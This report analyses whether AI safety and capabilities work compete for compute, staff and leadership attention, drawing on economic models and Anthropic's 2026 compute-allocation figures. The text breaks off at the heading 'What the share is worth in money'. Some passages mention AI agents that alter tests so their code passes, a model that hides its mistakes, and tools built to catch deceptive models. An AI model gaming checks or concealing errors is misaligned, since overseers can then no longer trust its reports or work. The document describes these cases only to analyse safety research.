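# Do AI Safety Work and Capabilities Work Compete for the Same Resources?

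## What competing for an input means

Companies that develop advanced AI systems do two broad kinds of technical work. Capabilities work is research and training meant to make the systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to make the systems less likely to cause harm. Both need computing power ("compute"), skilled people and the attention of the company's leaders, all of which are limited. Asking whether the two compete means asking whether giving more to safety sets back a company's capabilities work, and by how much.

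If safety and capabilities work compete one for one, a company that expands its safety research will develop its next model more slowly. It then has a commercial reason to keep safety research small, especially when its rivals do the same. People who want AI development to slow down might count the delay as another reason to support safety spending. If the two kinds of work help each other, the company can do more safety work with little sacrifice and may even profit from it. But then safety spending does little to slow development, and it might hasten the arrival of the systems people were worried about.

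### A lab with 100 units of compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company (a "lab") that splits its compute between three uses. Out of every 100 units, the lab initially uses 50 for capabilities research, 5 for safety research and 45 for serving customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests.

An hour on a chip is a rival input, meaning that it cannot serve two uses at once. Many other inputs in a lab, such as datasets and published training methods, are not rival, because two teams can use the same one at the same time. Gan's model divides all compute among safety research, advancing capability and serving customers, so a unit used for one is unavailable for the others. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, similarly describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", on which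 it draws for research, building models, customers and its own internal needs. Anthropic adds that demand has historically exceeded capacity. It also warns in the filing that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs badly, so the pool may be less fungible in practice than the phrase suggests.

The opportunity cost of a resource is what its best alternative use would have produced. Suppose the lab moves 5 more units into safety. If it takes them from capabilities research, the cost is a later next model. If it takes them from customers, the cost is lost service and lost revenue, and in Gan's model every new capability still arrives on its original date. So "safety competes with capabilities" describes only one of two possible trades. (Gan's model has the stock of chips growing at a fixed rate whatever customers pay. In a real company, revenue lost this year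 could mean fewer chips next year, and the cost could reach capabilities research in the end.)

Cutting compute also slows research by a smaller percentage than the cut. In Gan's baseline, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute. Cutting 5 of the 50 units, or 10 percent, slows research by about 5 percent, and halving the 50 slows it by about 29 percent. The exact figures depend on the choice of a square root, but some diminishing returns are plausible.

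Two activities are complements when more of one raises the value of the other. Complements can still be rivals for an input, because complementarity depends on the value of what they produce, not on the resources they use. For example, a safeguard classifier, which is a model that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, runs on chips that could have done other work. But if the company will not release a powerful model without a classifier, the classifier raises the value of all the research behind that model, and a stronger model makes the classifier more valuable.

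A spillover is an unintended effect of safety work on capability, or of capabilities work on safety. A safety technique has a spillover if it also makes a model better at programming, but a classifier that makes a programming model fit for release does not, because it leaves the model's skill unchanged. In an invented example, a lab moves 5 units from capabilities research to safety, and each unit produces, as a by-product, as much capability progress as a fifth of a unit of capabilities research. The net loss to capabilities is then 4 units' worth rather than 5. If the by-product were worth a full unit, there would be no loss, and if it were worth more, safety research would improve capability faster than capabilities research does. Whether the move slows capabilities therefore depends on the size of the spillover, not only on whether there is one.

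### The share, the next unit and the total

Arguments on this subject often fail to distinguish between the share of compute that safety work receives, the effect of giving it one more unit of compute, and how fast the total supply can grow.

In the example the share is 5 percent, which describes how the lab divided its chips but carries almost no information about how useful a sixth unit of safety compute would be. It would be as useful as the fifth if the safety researchers are queuing for chips, but would achieve very little if they already have all the chips they can use and lack people or ideas. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports Anthropic's caution that its own compute share does not directly represent its overall safety effort, because safety research often needs far less compute than training frontier models.

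How much other work is given up when a project uses more of an input depends on where the extra units come from, and some units look free. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch what a public account of a lab's compute might look like, and in their made-up example 7 percent of the compute is idle. This idle compute consists of spare machines on standby, machines that are down, and new racks that have not started work. The spares are needed to replace chips that fail, and the new racks will soon be wanted for other work. Safety researchers might be able to use some of this time for small experiments that can stop at a moment's notice, but hardly all of it.

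Safety and capabilities research can compete for compute even when the lab's total supply is growing. Suppose the lab triples its compute in a year, from 100 units to 300, and safety's share falls from 5 percent to 4. Safety research now has 12 units instead of 5, so a critic can correctly say that its share fell while the company's spokesman correctly says that its compute more than doubled. We can't tell from either figure whether the two kinds of research compete, because that depends on what else the lab could have done with its compute on the same date. Growth eases the conflict, since no team has to give up compute it already has, but giving safety a thirteenth unit out of the 300 still leaves one fewer for other work.

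A single lab's compute can also grow faster than the world's supply. The research group Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so part of their growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Some of this compute is rented. Epoch AI notes in its survey of who uses AI chips that SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. When one lab obtains extra compute for safety, it may be taking compute that another lab would have used, possibly for capabilities.

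### Compute, people and leadership attention

A lab's compute can grow quickly over a year but hardly changes within a week. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's internal forecasts show its data-centre capacity rising from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 amount. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion, according to a company filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A safety researcher who wants a thousand chips this week still has to compete with other projects for a nearly fixed supply, but a lab planning two years ahead is deciding how to divide chips that do not yet exist.

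People are slower. A lab can hire an experienced researcher from a competitor within weeks, but then the competitor is short of one, and the field as a whole gains researchers only as fast as newcomers learn the work. Until recently that would have been nearly the whole story. In the blog edition of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) list "automated or human labor" among the inputs to AI development, alongside compute for training and for experiments, and the automated part is growing fast. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, 凤凰网 reports, against less than 1 percent in February. ("Led" falls short of full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any of the work that Anthropic measured.)

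A lab can relieve a shortage of safety researchers by running a thousand copies of an AI research assistant, but it then has to find the chips for them. The copies use inference compute, which is the computing power a trained model uses when it works. Some of the competition for people therefore becomes competition for compute. How much of it shifts depends on what the copies still need from human supervisors, who remain scarce.

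Leadership attention expands least. Only a few people in a company can postpone a release, reorganise a department or settle a dispute between two research heads, and their working hours don't grow with the company's data centres. They can delegate, but the most important decisions tend to come back to them. Attention is also very hard to measure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic explaining that it chose to track compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The evidence is therefore best for compute and worst for attention, but that doesn't mean competition is fiercest for compute.

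### Where the line falls

The example depends on being able to distinguish the 5 units of safety research from the 50 units of capabilities research. In practice, a good deal of work advances both, whatever its purpose. This is called dual-use work, and the answer to the report's question changes depending on whether it is counted as safety or capabilities research.

The simplest rule is to count whatever the safety department runs as safety work. This is easy to apply, since a lab usually knows who started a job. But a company could easily game the rule by moving a group from its product department to its safety department, which would immediately raise its safety share without changing what any of its chips are used for. Even with honest managers, the rule leaves out safety benefits that come from other departments.

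Anthropic uses a stricter rule. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, puts safety research at about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one July week. According to 凤凰网, the company excluded from that figure any work that promotes both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, and it calls the figure conservative for both reasons. The rule suits a company that wants to avoid being accused of padding its safety figure, but it produces an undercount, possibly a large one if most useful safety work is dual-use.

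Two proposals from November 2026 would limit the compute that goes to capabilities work, so they need to define what counts as capabilities. Both serve plans for pacing, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay the arrival of AI of a given capability. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capability, including mixed work. Their examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support these activities. Their category for other research allows "minimal" effects on capability, without which "any" would cover nearly everything. They say that the exact definition matters little so long as companies cannot use the exempt compute in ways that advance capability much.

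Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why the definition is so broad. A limit on capabilities work has to slow AI progress even when companies relabel their projects to escape it. Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would achieve that, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to spend their remaining compute on safety and keeps models available to outside customers, which spreads power and information. So they exempt what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than exempt one that advances capabilities.

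Suppose the 5 safety units in the example are five one-unit projects, all under the safety department. The entries below are inferences from the wording of each rule, and a company or an auditor could dispute some of them.

| Project | By team | Anthropic's rule | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Safety | Mixed, so not safety | Capabilities |
| Interpretability tool | Safety | Safety | Not capabilities, if its effect on capability is minimal |
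| Misuse classifier | Safety | Outside the safety figure | Not capabilities (Dean and Larsen give safeguards their own category) |
| Test of hacking ability | Safety | Safety | Not capabilities, unless it helps to train stronger models |
| Training an agent not to cheat | Safety | Mixed, so not safety | Capabilities |
| Units outside capabilities or counted as safety | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A reward model scores another model's answers according to what people prefer. It is the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people like. A safety team may build a reward model to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but the same technique also makes the model more helpful. An essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter lists reward models among the methods that can use significant compute and drive capability.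 Under the two stricter rules, this project does not count as safety work.

Interpretability tools let researchers examine what happens inside a model as it works. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team now wants these tools to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, trace its causes, and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The first two uses look like safety work under any rule. The third is harder to classify, because a tool that can show which training data made a model deceptive might also show which data made it weak at algebra. If the lab started using the tool for that second purpose, the project would become dual-use even if the software stayed the same.

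The rules split differently on the misuse classifier. Almost everyone would agree that its purpose is safety, but Anthropic's figure for safety research doesn't include it. Dean and Larsen put it under safeguards, a separate category from capabilities and customer service. This makes economic sense because, once a classifier is in use, much of its cost comes from checking live traffic on chips that could have served more customers. It may well compete for compute most directly with customer service, not capabilities research.

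Whether the hacking test is safety work or capabilities work depends on how the lab uses the result. Dean and Larsen place evaluations under internal inference, which they divide by whether the work has significant effects on capability. A lab that runs the test once, to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, is doing safety work. If the training team runs the same code on the same chips every night and tries to raise the score, the lab is doing capabilities work.

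The last project is the hardest to classify. An agent, which is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, may be asked to repair a program until it passes its tests and alter the tests instead. Training that removes this habit addresses a form of dishonesty, which is a core concern of safety research. It also improves a product, because customers pay for programs that work. Westover and Sheffield want doubtful cases to count as capabilities, so this project would count as capabilities work. One could argue that it might instead pass as a narrow safety activity, because the training adds no new ability and only stops the agent from misusing the abilities it has.

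Without changing how it uses its chips, the lab can therefore report 5 units of safety research, or 2 units, or 3 units outside capabilities, including one for safeguards. Under the November proposals, its reported capabilities research rises from 50 units to 52.

The choice of rule also determines whether safety and capabilities work appear to compete. Sorting by team counts the reward model and the training against cheating as safety work, so safety work will appear to improve products and support capabilities work. If those projects are counted as capabilities work instead, the remaining safety work has little capability benefit by definition. It will appear to use chips without improving products, except where a classifier helps make a release possible. People who disagree about whether safety work helps a lab or slows it down may be describing the same lab under different rules.

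If a rule for classifying work as safety or capabilities decided what counted towards a compute limit, it would also change which work loses compute to a safety project. Once a lab reaches a limit on capabilities compute, any more compute for the training against cheating has to come out of capabilities research, because both count towards the limit, even if the lab has spare chips. The interpretability tool doesn't count towards it, so its compute can come from the compute used to serve customers. The lab would therefore have a reason to favour safety projects with no capability benefit, and it might drop dual-use projects that do more for safety per chip.

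## Economic models of how a lab divides its compute and effort

The lab with 50, 5 and 45 units comes from a model of what Gan calls a takeoff period. The period opens when AI can do a programmer's job, closes when AI outperforms the top human experts, and lasts 18 months if nothing slows the lab down. Two equations carry much of the argument:

x + s + i = 1

pace of capability research = φ × (xK)^ε

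Here x, s and i are the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers. K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. The productivity of research, φ, rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute, and Gan sets it to ½, which gives the square root.

Taking five percentage points from research slows it to √0.9 of its previous pace, the 5 percent slowdown described earlier. The lab would finish about a month late with a constant stock of chips, but only about 0.6 months late with the growing stock, because it reaches the later stages when it has more compute. For a lab that halves its research share, Gan calculates a delay of 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if the stock of chips didn't grow.

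Taking the five points from customers causes no delay, but it reduces the service they receive. Gan values customer services at the square root of the compute that supplies them, so going from 45 points to 40 lowers the value customers receive during the period by about 5.7 percent.

Safety research has 10 points in both cases, twice what it had before, but this speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns something just from studying the models it has deployed, and that the other half also grows with the square root of compute.

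The model can estimate and compare the sizes of the two trades, but its results aren't evidence that safety and capabilities compete for compute, because its first equation makes them compete whatever numbers go into it. Gan takes the stock of chips as given, partly because one lab reports buying most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. This is reasonable over 18 months but much less so over five years, when a safety team's demand for chips could change how many the company orders. Taking compute from customers also can't delay capability in this model, because the pace equation leaves customers out.

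### Who should give up the compute

In Gan's model, a regulator rather than the lab sets the lab's resource shares, aiming to minimise the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must keep the services that customers lose within a cap and cannot delay any capability by more than 12 months.

Slowing capabilities research has two opposite effects on the danger. The lab spends more months at each level of capability, which adds danger because a model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. But safety knowledge also has more time to accumulate, and it reduces all later danger. In the baseline, the second effect is larger, and moving a point of compute to safety from capabilities research removes 25 percent more danger than moving it from serving customers. If safety research were only a tenth as productive,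 taking the compute from customers would remove more danger.

Taking compute for safety from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period, and that delay can hurt customers more than giving up their own compute would. When the period ends, the lab no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its chips. If customers can use those chips at once, their share jumps to 95 percent, and each week of delay postpones that gain. Gan considers a lab that has already raised safety's share to about 15 percent by taking compute from customers. Taking one more percentage point from research then causes customers about 1.7 times the loss of taking it from them directly. That outweighs research's 25 percent advantage, so the compute should come from customers. If customers can't use the freed chips, perhaps because the lab built them for training, taking a point from research hurts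 them slightly less than taking it from them directly, and research should give up some compute too.

Customers are a cheaper source of safety compute than research only when the customer share after the period ends is above 63.5 percent, the break-even point that Gan calls the funding threshold.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With ε at 0.3 instead of 0.5, cutting research compute causes little delay and the threshold rises to 98 percent, so the compute should come from research however much customers could use. With ε at 1, when the pace is proportional to compute, the threshold falls to 41 percent, and the compute should come from customers even if they can't use the freed chips. Starting with 65 percent of compute in research instead of 50 raises the threshold to 97 percent. (According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute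 spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.) The threshold also rises if most safety learning needs no compute, because slowing research still gives all that learning more time while extra chips help little. It rises with the size of the sacrifice too, because once customers have given up a lot, each further unit matters more to them. The length of the takeoff period hardly affects it.

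The threshold changes most with how Gan values customer services. Replacing the square root with a fourth root raises it from 63.5 percent to 240 percent. Gan notes that estimates of how demand for AI output responds to price imply an exponent near zero, and an exponent of 0.1 gives a threshold of 59,989 percent. The exercise shows which quantities matter, but we can't draw a conclusion about any real lab until someone measures them.

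The probabilities of catastrophe need even more caution, because they depend on judgments used as inputs. The 75 percent probability at full speed is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So is a second judgment, that a stricter safety regime would lower the probability to 40 percent. Gan interprets that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match, and acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. With these inputs, devoting a constant share of compute to safety lowers the probability to about 58 percent and reduces customers' services by 11.5 percent. If the lab uses the safety compute mostly at the start, the probability falls to 51 percent, since early knowledge protects against everything that follows and customers lose less while the stock of chips is small.

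Starting from 25 percent, the same early spending lowers the risk to 14 percent, and the funding threshold doesn't change. The starting risk therefore affects the final risk but not the choice of source. The final risk also depends on the assumption that the danger stops when the takeoff period ends. When Gan lets the danger continue at full strength, a rule much like the constant one leaves the risk above 99 percent.

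### When safety work also advances capability

Gan also considers a version with spillover, in which each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of research compute. In the pace equation, x becomes x + 0.2s, so the lab's initial 50 points of research and 5 points of safety are equivalent to 51 points of research.

Moving five points from research to safety then slows research by 4 percent instead of 5. Moving them from customers to safety raises the 51 to 52 and speeds up research by about 1 percent, so the lab finishes roughly three days early. If safety work has any spillover, then, taking resources for it from customers brings capability forward, which people who want slower AI development would consider a drawback. Gan's regulator would consider it a benefit, because customers get better models sooner and the regulator can use the difference for more safety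 work.

Gan models 13 versions of the safety technology and has the regulator commit to fixed shares before learning which version is true. In the ten versions without spillover, this raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with an informed choice. With spillover, the increase reaches 5.9 points. Knowing beforehand whether there is spillover would eliminate that increase when customers can use the freed chips, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all.

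The fifth is an assumption, and it applies equally to every kind of safety work. In the example lab, a reward model probably has a much higher spillover than a test of hacking ability, so a lab could change its average just by changing which safety projects it runs.

### Labs with rivals

A real company divides its compute and effort between safety and capabilities while watching its competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a company that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to a less cautious one. Economists have built several models of this competition, which differ in whether they treat total compute as fixed.

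In the race that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set up, each developer buys compute at a market price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets stronger. A high θ means a large safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the capability, speed or money that a developer loses by making its system safer.

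If α and β are both ½ and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its performance compute must quadruple its safety compute to keep the same odds of avoiding disaster. If it only doubles both, odds of 9 to 1 drop to about 6.4 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 percent to nearly 14. If θ is ½ instead, doubling both improves the odds to almost 11 to 1. This is the intuition for the paper's main result, that among identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller.

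Jensen and colleagues put no limit on how much compute a developer can buy, so it can add chips for safety without taking any from the performance team. Safety still suffers in the race because stronger systems are harder to make safe and money spent on safety doesn't raise the chance of winning. So safety and capability can conflict even when chips are plentiful. The conflict can disappear if θ is negative, which means that better performance comes with better safety. Jensen and colleagues allow for this case and suggest it might happen where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

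In the same model, a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes a disaster more likely. But if one developer gets compute at a very low price, its rivals drop out of contention and it can put resources into safety. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters rather than by proving them, and they had little data on how safety scales with compute.

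*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) again assumes fixed resources. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people, and whatever a firm puts into speed it can't put into safety. As in Gan's model, that assumption guarantees the trade-off. The paper adds that when the same total resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

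A calculation with the contest rule from Jensen and colleagues helps to explain why. In a race between two equal firms, one that raises its performance by 10 percent increases its chance of winning from 50 percent to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. Among ten equal firms, the same improvement increases its chance from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent. Extra speed is therefore worth proportionally more to a firm with more rivals.

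In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the danger when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but it increases the danger when there are more. In this model, the effect of additional compute therefore depends on how many firms are racing, while in Jensen and colleagues' model it depends on how quickly stronger systems become harder to secure. Neither paper rules out that both matter.

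Rivalry is also only one of the reasons a lab might go too fast. Gan's companion paper on competing labs, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates it from impatience and from the harm that a lab's speed imposes on others. There is some behavioural evidence that rivalry has this effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to match their rival's choice from the previous round, while their own previous choice predicted very little. The board of an AI company may not behave like players in a stylised game. But if labs do match their rivals, that would help explain Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may get its competitors to slow down too.

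### Cheaper safety and more risk

When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies this idea to AI developers, using a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align AI systems and share it with everyone. Each company could keep its planned level of performance and enjoy the lower risk, or it could build a more powerful system that is about as risky as before. Competition pushes companies toward the more powerful system, which can cancel the entire safety benefit of the breakthrough.

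This can happen without competition. Suppose a hypothetical lab with no rivals chooses a level of capability C. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−C/S), where S measures how good the available safety methods are, and it gains nothing if there is a disaster. The table shows what happens when S rises from 1 to 2, under four assumptions about what the lab gains from capability.

| Lab's gain if there is no disaster | Risk before | Risk after, with capability unchanged | Risk after the lab adjusts |
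|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to C | 63% | 39% | 63% |
| Levels off as C grows (1 − e^(−C)) | 50% | 29% | 42% |
| Proportional to C, but C can't exceed 1 | 63% | 39% | 39% |
| Proportional to 1 + C | 0% | 0% | 39% |

In the top row, the lab doubles its capability and the risk ends up where it started. If the gains from capability level off, the lab still builds something stronger, but the increase is smaller and a bit over a third of the safety improvement remains. This is probably closer to a normal business, where each increment of capability is worth less than the last. If capability is capped, the lab can't increase it and keeps the whole safety improvement. In the bottom row, the lab is reasonably content without the system and at first doesn't build it. Better safety methods make building it worth the risk, so the risk rises from zero.

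Modeling Cooperation concludes from the ceiling on performance that small safety improvements help most with companies that care little about safety, since those companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. A company that was holding back out of caution can respond by holding back less. The group adds that a safety improvement might also raise the ceiling, in which case companies already at the ceiling would offset some of the safety gain by pushing performance further.

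Risk compensation doesn't require any spillover in the technical sense. The safety method in the example adds nothing to what a model can do. It changes how much capability the lab is willing to build, so the two activities become complements in the lab's plans even if they use the same chips. Fudenberg and Koh take this furthest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where the level of capability that is safe rises over time and two firms choose how fast to advance. In one pattern of behaviour they study, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. While the leader waits, a safety advance is exactly what lets it move again. (Safety progress costs the firms no compute in this model, so the paper can't show whether paying for it would slow them down.)

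All of this assumes that a developer weighs safety against usefulness and picks the best combination. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by how much safety they gain for the usefulness they give up. A company that installs a safeguard because a customer or regulator insists on it may never do the calculation in the table, and might not take more risk when safety becomes easier to achieve.

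Rules can go wrong in a similar way if they bind only part of an industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialist firms that adapt its system for particular uses. In the model, a weak minimum safety standard can backfire if it applies only to the specialists. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists can improve safety and performance compared with no rules, because each side then knows what the other has committed to. Safety and performance would still seem to compete if one looked at a single firm.

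### Attention and measurable results

The most useful economic model of leadership attention comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well.

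In a simple version of the model, a worker divides their attention between two equally tiring tasks, only one of which is measured. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on the measured task. Without a bonus, the worker is still willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how the hours are split, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. With any positive bonus, the worker gives all their attention to the measured task, because only that task earns extra pay. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus is therefore zero.

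A director of research at an AI company is in a similar position. Everyone can see a benchmark score or a release date, but much safety work succeeds when nothing bad happens, and it may take years to find out whether the work made the difference. If the director's pay and standing depend on visible results, the model predicts that the director will shift attention towards them, even if nobody in the company has decided that safety matters less. Compute might well shift too, since the director also decides which requests for it to approve.

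Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. The second may work better for safety. A safety bonus would need a score, and if that score measured how often a model refuses dangerous requests, employees would focus on refusals and give less attention to problems the score misses, much as the teachers focused on the tests. A lab could instead remove a bonus for launching on time, which requires no safety score.

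The all-or-nothing result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the worker's time. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both. For example, an engineer who studies why an AI model fails at long programming jobs may discover that it has been hiding its mistakes. A capability bonus would then do less damage to safety than the simple economic model implies, and could even improve safety.

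The paper also finds that an employer should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A separate safety department with its own goals fits that advice and lets its staff concentrate on safety. But somebody still has to divide the chips between the departments and decide whether a safety concern is serious enough to delay a release. That job includes both kinds of task, and a company can't split it without handing the same decision to someone else.

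## What companies report about where their compute goes

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The measurements cover how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. According to Wheatley, Anthropic included compute because compute allocation shows what a developer is concentrating on and how that changes over time.

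The 6 percent figure for safety research mentioned earlier comes from the compute measurement and covers the week from 13 to 20 July. It is a share of the lab's R&D compute (computing power for experiments and for training models), not of all its chips.

### One week in July

A figure like this depends on which jobs are labeled as safety research, and Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels. If safety jobs using 2 percent of R&D compute were labeled as something else, the true share would be 8 percent, a third higher than the reported 6 percent. An equal error in the other direction would put the true share at 4 percent.

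Safety's share of compute in a single week also depends on what else the lab is running. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute, other experiments use 64, and a large training run uses 30. Safety's share is 6 percent. If the training run then finishes and its chips serve customers for a week, those 30 units drop out of the total. Safety's share rises to 6 units out of 70, or 8.6 percent, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

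Anthropic's decision to leave out dual-use work could matter more. If a tenth of the other 94 percent went to dual-use work, counting it as safety work would raise the safety share from 6 percent to more than 15 percent.

Some safety work uses very little compute. A researcher can spend a month designing a test for deception and then run it in an afternoon. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible when they define what a limit on capabilities work should cover. That is sensible for their purpose, but measuring safety work in chip-hours makes the same activities look negligible, and some of them may be the best safety work a lab does.

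凤凰网 and EconoTimes agree on the 6 percent figure but disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12 percent, measures. 凤凰网 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI systems carry out, which would mean that Anthropic's AI research agents devote twice as large a share of their compute to safety as the lab does overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require measuring that share. This slightly favours the EconoTimes reading but doesn't settle the matter, so it would be unwise to quote 12 percent as a safety figure.

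So far, these numbers come only from Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic regards the measurements as prototypes, and that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. It also expects the numbers to change if the labs agree to slow down.

### The other 94 percent

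*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of AI developers' R&D compute goes to the runs that produce released models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training each company's released models from the amount of computation used, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them. They then compared the totals with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

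| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the money went to experiments at various scales, to generating synthetic data, and to models the companies never released. These estimates are highly uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and leaving out that family of models lowers it to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for each other, so final training runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

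Six percent looks less small next to OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute budget, only about 10 percent of which went to models that were eventually released to the public. The comparison is loose because it involves different companies and years, but it suggests that a safety team asking for more chips is mostly competing with other experiments. Training a major model requires a large block of connected chips for weeks, and a manager is unlikely to break up that block for a small safety study. Experiments are easier to postpone. If managers postpone the least promising ones, capabilities research loses less than the same number of chips produces on average.

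A rough calculation shows how much the whole 6 percent might be costing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose Anthropic had stopped its safety research in July and given the chips to capabilities researchers. If everything else in the R&D total was already capabilities work, capabilities compute would have risen from 94 units to 100, and progress would have sped up by about 2.8 percent, or 3.1 percent using Gan's square root. A project that would have taken a year would finish 10 or 11 days early. This estimate ignores the safety researchers, who could also have moved to capabilities work, and any capability progress their safety research was producing. Still, when safety research uses 6 percent of R&D compute, the loss of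 that compute alone is too small to explain one lab falling far behind another.

Lending chips to a safety team may be slowing capabilities research more than it used to. Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI itself accounted for 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. In the formula, labour and compute are complements, so if AI agents double research labour, one more chip adds about 46 percent more progress than before. Capabilities research then loses more progress if the lab lends that chip to the safety team. But safety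 researchers have the same agents, and would presumably get more out of the chip too.

### What the share is worth in money

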